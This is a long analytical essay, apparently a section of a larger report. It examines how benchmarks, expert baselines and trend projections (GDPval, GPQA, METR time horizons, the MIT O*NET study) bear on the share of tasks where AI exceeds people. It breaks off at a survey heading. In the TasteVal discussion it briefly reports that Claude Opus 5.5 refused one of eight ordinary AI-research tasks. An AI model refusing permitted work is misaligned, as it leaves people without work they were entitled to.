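Task length can't be the main reason for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Suppose a model has the same chance of keeping up with a professional through each hour of a task. GPT-5.5's 84.9% on seven-hour tasks would then imply 97.7% per hour and 51% over 28.9 hours, but it scored only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The calculation is crude, but a better one wouldn't close such a wide gap. APEX-Agents also has the shortest tasks in the table, yet its best score in February was less than half of GDPval's.

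File types probably matter more. The Remote Labor Index asks for 3D models, animations and technical drawings, and the agents worked on Linux computers, which can't run standard programs such as Photoshop. In one setup, they had to generate video with a separate Google model that often made mistakes in written text, so the agent's score depended partly on that model. File types affected GDPval too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) points out that Claude Opus 4.1 did well on PDFs and spreadsheets but far worse than people on plain text. More than 80% of the deliverables were PDFs, spreadsheets or other special formats, so this lifted its overall result.

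Incomplete briefs help explain the low scores on GDPx and in Epoch's office, where finding the relevant facts is part of the job. In AA-Briefcase's office projects, those facts are scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models miss whole files on that test, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can only be found by combining several sources. Incomplete briefs can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where the model gets everything it needs.

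The same work can score near the top or near the bottom of the scale, depending on the standard for success. Fable 5.2 met about 82% of Epoch's requirements but completed none of the tasks. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score of any model in June 2026, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have much more similar standards, since both judge AI work by whether it is at least as good as a person's, so the difference between their scores must come mostly from the tasks themselves.

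The tasks in APEX-Agents and GDPx were filtered by how models performed on them, so their scores are unsuitable for estimating the share of paid work that AI does as well as people. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are better evidence. GDPval supports a high share for well-specified office documents, and the Remote Labor Index supports a share below half for freelance projects that are mostly visual. Neither covers work that depends on talking to people.

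### High scores and small economic effects

Models matched professionals on GDPval within months of its release, but AI's effects on the economy remained small. In February 2026, Epoch AI argued that GDPval had therefore fallen short as an early indicator of automation. It blamed the usual preference for tasks that are easy to grade, because success on those doesn't carry over well to messier work.

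One reply is that deployment takes time. Epoch's criticism came only five months after GDPval's release, while electricity and computers took years or decades to spread.

The other reply is that GDPval measures only part of a job. It tests whether a model can produce a document from complete instructions, and it leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or proprietary software. Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores on such tests would change jobs more than eliminate them, with workers spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

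If slow adoption is the whole explanation, the economic effects should arrive even if models stop improving, but if the missing parts of the job are the obstacle, much of the effect has to wait for better models. Epoch's later tests favor the second explanation, because models newer and stronger than those that reached parity on GDPval still produced work that Epoch would have sent back. Epoch also began to automate the chart-making task once a model could do it well enough, which supports the same explanation. Most employers would probably take longer to automate such a task, though, because Epoch studies AI for a living.

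A test score also doesn't show how much time an AI saves, because that depends partly on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person seven hours, and an AI does it acceptably 85% of the time. Someone checks the AI's work and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. If checking takes one hour, the average time per task falls to about two hours, a saving of 71%. If the AI has the same score but its mistakes are subtle and checking takes four hours, the average is about five hours, a saving of 28%.

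## What academic and reasoning tests show

Academic tests are easier to grade than office work because most of their questions have an agreed answer. These tests are the usual evidence for claims that AI now exceeds experts in most academic subjects. Such claims are also about a share, but of subjects rather than tasks.

### Counting subjects

To count the subjects in which AI exceeds experts, evaluators need a list of subjects, a test for each, and scores on that test from experts in the subject. They also need a rule for close results, because if AI and experts were equally good in all of 57 subjects, AI would still lead in about half of them by chance. Counting a win only when AI's lead exceeds its 95% margin of error would reduce these chance wins to one or two.

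The list of 57 subjects comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It counts elementary, high school and college mathematics as three subjects. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, has only 14 fields, including one for all of mathematics. It might be better to count the fields in which universities award doctorates, because each has a recognizable group of experts to compare AI with.

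MMLU has no proper expert baseline. Its creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam takers where they had the data and educated guesses where they didn't. The leading models have since passed 90%, but a single estimate for the whole test can't show in which subjects they outperform experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also cites a finding that 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors in their official answers, so a lead of one or two points means little.

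Stanford HAI gives a much higher error rate, 42%, for GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but the rate across the whole test is probably far lower. Its chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the fraction of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty.

GPQA compares models with human experts on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer with a web search. When it came out in late 2023, experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized afterward, and the best model scored 39%. On Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, the best model reached 93% in 2025, compared with an expert baseline of 81.2%. The Diamond questions were chosen partly because experts had answered them correctly, so this baseline overstates expert performance.

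A 12-point lead on 198 questions is larger than the margin of error, which is between six and seven points. But GPQA covers only three sciences, so it can add at most three subjects to a count of those in which AI beats humans. If the questions were split evenly among the three, the margin of error for each would be about 11 points, and a 12-point lead would barely exceed it.

Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects, with 2,700 very hard questions. Its creators rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which guaranteed low scores at the start. The best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year, according to figures Stanford HAI published in early 2026. Specialists wrote the questions, but no group of experts in each subject took the exam, so 38.3% might be better or worse than a typical professor would score on the questions in their own field.

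None of these tests supports a statement such as "AI exceeds experts in 50 of 57 subjects". GPQA provides good evidence for three sciences, but comparing AI with experts in most other subjects would first require paying experts to take a test.

### Where AI has passed the human baseline

Stanford HAI's 2026 index compares AI with people on several other tests:

| Test | Best AI | People | Date of AI result |
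|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate science | 93% | 81.2% (experts) | 2025 |
| LongBench v2: questions about long documents | 57.7% | 53.7% (experts with 15 minutes) | 2025 |
| MMMU: college questions with images | 88.2% | 88.6% (best expert) | February 2026 |
| WebArena: tasks on websites | 74.3% | 78.2% | Early 2026 |
| OSWorld: tasks on a desktop computer | 66.3% | 72.4% | 2025 |

The human baselines differ from row to row. On MMMU, AI trails the best expert by 0.4 points, so it probably outperforms a typical one. On LongBench v2, the experts had 15 minutes for each question and might have beaten AI with more time. The index also lists AI as at or above human level on SuperGLUE, whose human baseline Declerck and colleagues found unreliable. All these results predate the models of late 2026, which may well have closed the small gaps on WebArena and OSWorld.

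Such gaps can close quickly on reasoning puzzles. Margondai and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar patterns, as one of the areas where people have a more durable advantage over AI. When it came out in 2025, models scored under 5%, while people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. AI has since made similar gains on ARC-AGI-3.

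AFP reported in July 2026 that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, earned perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. The AI systems beat about 99% of the contestants and tied with the rest. The contestants are school students, so this result alone doesn't show how AI compares with professional mathematicians.

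FrontierMath's Tier 4 is closer to research. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026, up from a best score of about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Epoch has declared the tier saturated. Probably no mathematician could match that score across all the fields it covers, though a specialist might in one of them.

### Clocks and household chores

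Reading analog clocks is the best-known example of an easy task that AI does badly. When ClockBench, a test with 180 clock faces, came out in September 2025, the best model got 13.3% right. The best score had risen to 50.6% by March 2026. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7% by September, compared with 90.7% for people. The original human baseline came from only five people, but the 24-point gap is too large for that to matter much. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol.

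The models' mistakes were also bigger. In Stanford HAI's figures from March, models that got the time wrong had a median error of one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people. In one study, models trained on 5,000 artificial clock images improved on familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the two hands, it also got worse at judging which way they pointed.

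In a 2025 competition, the best team fully completed tasks 12.4% of the time in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of 1,000 household activities that people said they wanted robots to do. With partial credit, the team scored 26%. The result is usually reported as household robots succeeding at 12% of "real" household tasks, wording that Stanford HAI uses in its summary and Margondai and colleagues repeat, although the tasks were simulated. Physical robots might have done worse, because a real kitchen is less predictable than a simulated one.

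Margondai and colleagues assumed a human baseline of 100%, without measuring people on the same tasks, because people do such chores routinely. That assumption is close enough for a gap this wide. But the result doesn't extend to all physical tasks. By late 2025, Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week, and Stanford HAI calls their early safety records promising.

### Designing experiments

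People also used to outperform AI on long research tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison from Stanford HAI's 2025 index in which AI agents scored about four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours each.

*TasteVal* tested a narrower research skill in 2026 and got a different result. Researchers use "taste" to mean good judgment about which problems to solve, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The test covered choosing experiments and drawing conclusions, on eight AI research tasks such as choosing data for training a language model. The tested AI described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran it and reported back. The human experts used the same agent, so neither side gained from being better at coding.

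Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing hours the expert needs to reach a score / computing hours the AI needs to reach it

An AI that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieves in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it beat a baseline made up of the best expert attempt on each task. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 1.68, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 includes 1, so it may not be better than the experts.

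The average multiplier doesn't measure the share of tasks on which a model beat the experts. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and multipliers often differed enormously between tasks. A model that needed a hundredth of the experts' computing time on two of seven tasks, and twice their time on the other five, would have an average multiplier of about 2.3 despite beating the experts on only two tasks.

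People kept some advantages. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Every task also came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts were never tested without the score.

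None of the 540 final submissions from 18 AI models contained a major component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing method, and 8% modified a known component.

The test doesn't cover choosing which problems are worth solving. It also covers only AI research, and a chemist's or a historian's judgment may depend on different knowledge.

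### From the exam to the subject

An exam covers the part of a subject that someone can turn into questions with known answers. It is still useful for judging a person's wider ability, because someone who passes a hard chemistry exam has usually also spent years in a laboratory. An AI may have learned the same answers from text alone, so its score is weaker evidence of its ability in the rest of chemistry. Margondai and colleagues cite research on "Potemkin understanding", in which models passed tests of a concept but failed to apply it.

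In a 2025 study by Microsoft researchers, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. Margondai and colleagues point out that the cases were unusually difficult and that the physicians were generalists who weren't allowed to use search engines or ask colleagues. The result is good evidence that the system was better than an unaided generalist at diagnosing difficult published cases, but not that it was better at medicine, which also involves examining patients and persuading them to follow a treatment.

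To compare AI with experts across a whole subject rather than on an exam, evaluators would have to list what practitioners do, weight each activity and test AI against experts on it. TasteVal tests one such activity in AI research, but most subjects have little besides exams.

### Do open problems settle it for mathematics?

The case for skipping this procedure is strongest in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that nobody had been able to solve. An open problem has no answer to memorize, AI is compared with every specialist who has tried it, and a proof is either right or wrong. If AI can solve problems that the best mathematicians could not, testing whether it also beats them on exams seems pointless.

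In late 2026, AI solved or helped solve several open problems in mathematics and computer science. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. The model took 88 hours and used thousands of AI agents working in parallel. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about the limits of approximate solutions to hard computing problems, which OpenAI released in October. In November, AI helped resolve the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, about the possible shapes of four-dimensional spheres.

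A list of successes doesn't give a share, because companies may not announce the problems their models failed to solve. The seven Millennium Prize Problems are a better sample, since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000, long before anyone could test AI on them. Grigori Perelman solved one in 2002–2003, and AI has now solved or helped to solve two. According to Yam News, three others and half of a fourth were still open in late November 2026. AI's share is two out of seven if unsolved problems are counted, or two out of three if they are left out. The sample is tiny, but people had more than two decades to work on the problems before AI could attempt them.

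The human contribution to some of these results is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on related equations with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach after word of it spread. OpenAI denied having access to their work. If the accusation were true, the AI would still deserve credit for the proof, but less for finding the approach.

Many leading mathematicians accept that AI has these abilities but reject the conclusion that it has overtaken people at mathematics as a whole. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a statement by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. They agree that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. A famous problem used to be a good proxy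 because whoever solved it usually had to develop new ideas, which others then simplified and taught. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a signatory, compares an AI proof to being airdropped on the summit of Mount Everest instead of climbing it.

The share of mathematical tasks on which AI exceeds humans depends on how those tasks are weighted. If explaining proofs, connecting ideas and asking new questions count for most of mathematics, AI could outperform humans at proving every theorem and still have a low share. AI may be weaker at explaining proofs. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* notes that the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper has little of the explanation mathematicians normally provide. However, OpenAI published it in a hurry, and a model asked for a clear textbook chapter might have written one.

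Other mathematicians disagree about the goal itself. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who want to understand in order to solve problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, puts himself in the second group and doesn't want to tell its members that their attitude is wrong. Their goal is to solve problems, so the open problems are direct evidence about it.

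Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further objections. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for results and publications. Proofs therefore count for a lot by the profession's own working standard.

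There is strong evidence that AI exceeds people at proving theorems. The broader claim that AI is better at mathematics needs more evidence, such as a blind test in which students learn a new result from an explanation by AI or by a mathematician. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that mathematicians who could imagine AI beating people at every mathematical task still objected to calling mathematics "solved", because people have other reasons to do it.

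### One number for an uneven profile

Five comparisons so far are fairly clear. AI is ahead on graduate science questions, proving theorems and designing AI experiments, while people were ahead at reading clocks and doing household chores when researchers last measured them. If these abilities are weighted equally, AI leads on 60% of them. Leaving out the chores raises its share to 75%, and keeping only the academic abilities raises it to 100%. If the chores are counted as the 1,000 separate activities in BEHAVIOR-1K, and people are ahead at all of them, AI's share falls to 0.3%.

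The choice of tests matters more because AI's abilities don't rise and fall together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so for them a few tests can stand in for many. But an AI that can prove a famous conjecture may still misread a clock, so it is risky to assume anything about an ability nobody has tested.

AI's known weaknesses also tend to disappear first. Illingworth argues that AI improved at reading clocks once someone made a benchmark for it, because clock faces have right answers and anyone can produce more examples. Neither is true of judging whether a plan will exhaust the person carrying it out. Tested abilities may therefore improve faster than untested ones.

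## Projecting the share from measured trends

Projecting the share requires results on the same kind of task from models released at different times. For paid work, the broadest such results come from Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, who tested 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

### The MIT study of text-based tasks

Mertens and colleagues started with 18,786 O*NET tasks and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. This left 11,768 tasks, or 63%. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of each task, and the models being tested answered in up to 700 words. The July 2026 version of the study has results for 6,648 of the tasks.

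The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each saw answers from five models, without being told that AI had written them, and scored them from 1 to 9. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements and a manager could use it without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across 60,845 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

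Only the last figure is about AI exceeding people, and its human baseline is the rater's idea of an average worker, because nobody did the tasks for comparison. The study's headline results use the "minimally sufficient" bar of 7, and plenty of work that meets it is worse than a typical employee's.

Success varied less between kinds of work than one might expect, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The repair figure covers only tasks that a model can attempt in text, so it doesn't show that AI can do physical repairs.

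The success rate also fell only slowly as tasks got longer, from about 63% on tasks that take a person one hour to 57% on tasks that take ten hours, according to the fitted curve. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", in which AI improves gradually on tasks of all lengths. The alternative is a "crashing wave", in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length. Workers would get years of warning from a rising tide but very little from a crashing wave.

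In METR's earlier data on software tasks, AI success falls more steeply as tasks get longer than it does in the MIT study. If an AI succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, METR's slope implies that it succeeds on about 25% of ten-hour tasks, compared with 43% for the MIT slope. Mertens and colleagues checked whether METR's very short tasks or errors in its reported task lengths caused the difference, and concluded that neither explained much of it. They think the kind of task matters more, since one early mistake can ruin a long piece of software. The MIT study's format may also contribute, because a task that fits in a prompt of about 150 words and an answer of 700 may be simpler than most work that takes a week, even if a rater estimated that it would take a week.

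Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, the best models will produce minimally sufficient work 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The projected range is 85% to 96% for work of average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for superior work. Each range reflects the difference between long and short tasks and does not include uncertainty about the trend.

Fortune reported in April 2026 that a preliminary version of the projection put minimally sufficient work at 80% to 95% by 2029. One more year at the measured pace would raise that range to about 85% to 96%, so the July version is slightly more optimistic.

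### Extending a percentage

The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, or two percentage points per quarter. Adding two points for each of the 21 quarters to the end of 2030 gives an impossible 112%.

The usual solution is to extend the trend in the odds instead. The odds are the number of successes per failure, or p / (1 − p) for a success rate p. As the success rate rose from 60% to 70% over five quarters, the odds rose from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of 1.56. If they keep growing at that pace, they will reach 14.9 at the end of 2030, a success rate of 94%.

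Statisticians normally do this with the logarithm of the odds, because steady multiplication then becomes a straight line:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds were 0.405 in mid-2024 and 0.847 five quarters later, a rise of 0.088 per quarter. After another 21 quarters they reach 2.70, and converting back gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.70)) = 0.94

On this scale, the same improvement in ability has very different effects on the percentage, depending on where it starts. Here is what happens when the odds triple:

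| Success rate before | After the odds triple | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

A share of tasks behaves this way when most tasks are of medium difficulty and few are very easy or very hard. An improving AI passes a few tasks at first, then many, and then the last hard ones slowly. People who see the share go from 10% to 25% to 50% may wrongly expect it to reach 100% soon. If they later see it rise from 96% to 97%, they may wrongly conclude that AI has stopped improving. At the pace in the example, the success rate wouldn't reach 99% until about 2036.

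The projection is also sensitive to small errors in the data. If the true rate in late 2025 was 68% instead of 70%, the same method gives 90% at the end of 2030, and if it was 72%, it gives 96%. An employer would have to deal with two and a half times as many failures at 90% as at 96%.

### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time a person takes to do the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Task length has no maximum, so the time horizon can keep growing after success rates have flattened.

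METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean so that one very slow person has less effect. It runs the model six times on each task. It then fits an S-shaped curve for the model's chance of success on a task of length T:

log-odds of success = a − b × log T

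The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are 0, and the 80% time horizon is the task length at which they are 1.39. The two can differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% can have different success rates on different two-hour tasks. On tasks of around that length, METR found GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

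The 50% horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time, has grown very fast. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. However, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and few were left. METR (2026) had already expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

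METR added much longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is presumably the horizon at a 50% success rate, which METR normally uses for its headline figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, a horizon of four hours at an 80% success rate.

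A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so going from a one-week to a one-year horizon takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. If the doubling time stays the same, models would reach a one-year horizon around July 2028.

But a one-year horizon wouldn't mean that AI exceeds people at nearly all tasks. Most tasks in the MIT study take between one and ten hours, and in Epoch's tests on its own work, current models still fall short on many tasks of that length. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, where METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

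The measure doesn't test whether AI outperforms people, either. A model succeeds by passing an automatic check, and the human times leave out everyone who failed. The people were also new to each project, so someone who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were too few and too similar to its own staff, and that the tasks are unrealistic because they involve no coordination with others and rarely punish mistakes. These faults make the absolute task lengths doubtful, but they affect the trend less because METR uses the same human times for every model.

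Doubling times can mislead when people compare them across studies. The MIT results imply that the length of text-based tasks that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 3.6. But longer tasks in the MIT study were only slightly harder than shorter ones, so each doubling adds only about two percentage points to the success rate on any given task. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

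The measured time horizon depends heavily on which tasks are used, as recent data from inside AI companies show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably two or three hours in October, when METR's figure was about a week.

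Naam, who argues that forecasters should stop relying on METR's chart, makes the same comparison at 80% success. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and says estimates based on METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap probably arises because METR timed newcomers, and an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave METR-based estimates three to four times as long, which fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

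A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace, so someone who expects fast progress might argue that real work is only a year and a half behind. Naam argues that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the delay is getting longer, though four months is a short period.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and human levels

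The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped curve for whole benchmarks. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the score rises with capability. As C rises steadily, scores on one benchmark after another rise faster and then level off. The index can therefore follow a straight line for years even when scores on no single benchmark do.

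Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's data, reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 months at the second, close to what METR finds directly.

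A value on the index isn't a share of tasks and doesn't by itself show how AI compares with people. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried in 2026 to make such a scale easier to interpret by placing people on it. It used the "Rosetta Stone", the framework behind Epoch's index, which has its own units. The lab collected human scores from published benchmarks and entered each group of people as if it were another AI model:

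| Human group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

By this measure, AI passed the average human in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024, and domain experts in 2025. The lab extended the trend of the three best models in a straight line and forecast that AI would reach the top-performer level by October 2027, with a 95% confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

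The ranking of the human groups depends on which benchmarks the lab included. With all 38, the average human ranked above the domain experts. This happened because the scale rates tests as harder when AI does worse on them, and average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans but were hard for AI. To fix this, the lab removed eight benchmarks, leaving mainly technical and scientific ones. The forecast therefore covers only those skills and omits many of the tasks on which people had the clearest advantage.

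There are also very few human scores. The top-performer level rests on just two, both 90%. One is the best player's score on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. The other is the score of a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist on a test called MATH. The lab treats the medalist's score as a result on the hardest MATH questions, but it covers questions of all levels. The medalist would probably have done worse on the hardest ones alone, so the top-performer level may be too high and the forecast too late. A ten-month confidence interval looks much too narrow for a target this uncertain.

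Some of the lower levels have similar problems. On GPQA Diamond, skilled generalists scored 21.9%, worse than guessing among four answers, but the test's creators had chosen those questions partly because non-experts got them wrong. The committee's score on a finance test measures how often the experts agreed with one another.

So far, the forecast looks about right or slightly late. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 26 months before the forecast has AI reaching 4.53 in October 2027. If the lab's trend corresponds to Epoch's 14 points a year, but the best models have been gaining 16.4, going from GPT-5's level to 4.53 would take 22 months. AI would then reach 4.53 around June 2027, which is still within the interval.

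Mathematics is well ahead of this schedule. The lab named FrontierMath as one of its two hardest benchmarks, and its committee of experts had solved 35% of the questions they attempted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier, more than a year before the forecast date. However, FrontierMath is one benchmark, and the forecast is about a general level across many.

A commenter on the lab's post objected that AI can't have passed the average human "in some sense" when average humans still have jobs. The lab replied that it claimed only that models beat real experts on particular tests with time limits. This is a fair defense, but "domain expert level" is a misleading name for such a result.

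### What breaks an extrapolation

A change in the mix of tasks can change the measured success rate even if the agents stay the same. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers gave them equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If the researchers came to trust the agents more and made the harder kind 80% of the total, the rate would fall to 36%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as models improved, so the rise from 23% to 46% could understate or overstate the real gain. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but eventually becomes too easy, as METR's did.

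Grading errors can limit the measured share. If raters reject 10% of acceptable answers and never accept a bad one, the measured share can't exceed 90%. Measured rates of 60% and 70% would then correspond to true rates of 67% and 78%, and extending those to the end of 2030 gives a true rate of 97% and a measured rate of 88%. The simple projection of 94% would be too low for the true rate and too high for the measured one. The MIT study collected only about one rating per answer, so it can't show how often a second worker would have disagreed. To project a share past 90%, forecasters need to measure the graders' errors first.

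Progress may also speed up or slow down. If the log-odds in the earlier example rise at half the measured pace after 2025, the success rate at the end of 2030 is 86% instead of 94%. If they rise at twice the measured pace, it is 99%. Mertens and colleagues consider their projections an upper bound, because computing power has already grown by several orders of magnitude and further growth may become too expensive. They also see signs that improvements in algorithms are slowing.

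Their newest model dates from August 2025, though, and there is evidence that progress has sped up since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, progress could speed up further as the models get better.

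Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Growth that depends on spending would slow when money runs short. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The acceleration is also at one company that had been catching up with its rivals, so progress in the best models overall may have accelerated less.

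Finally, some kinds of work have no measured trend to project. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A single score of zero isn't enough to estimate a trend. The score could stay at zero for a decade or reach 50% within a year, and we can't tell which from the growth of time horizons on software tasks.

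The MIT study's tasks come from the 63% of O*NET tasks that GPT-4 judged suitable for language models, which leaves much room for disagreement about the whole economy. Suppose that by 2030 AI does better than an average worker on 78% to 91% of those tasks, as the study projects for superior quality. Its share of all O*NET tasks, weighted equally, could then range from 49%, if people stayed ahead on everything else, to 94%, if AI overtook them there too. Forecasters have to rely mainly on judgment for the other 37% of tasks.

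## Surveying AI researchers

For work with no measured trend, forecasters usually rely on surveys of AI researchers. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. News reports usually quote its estimate of the year by which AI has a 50% chance of being able to do every task better than people. In the latest round that estimate was 2042, but answers to a very similar question in the same round gave 2098.

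### Choosing whom to ask

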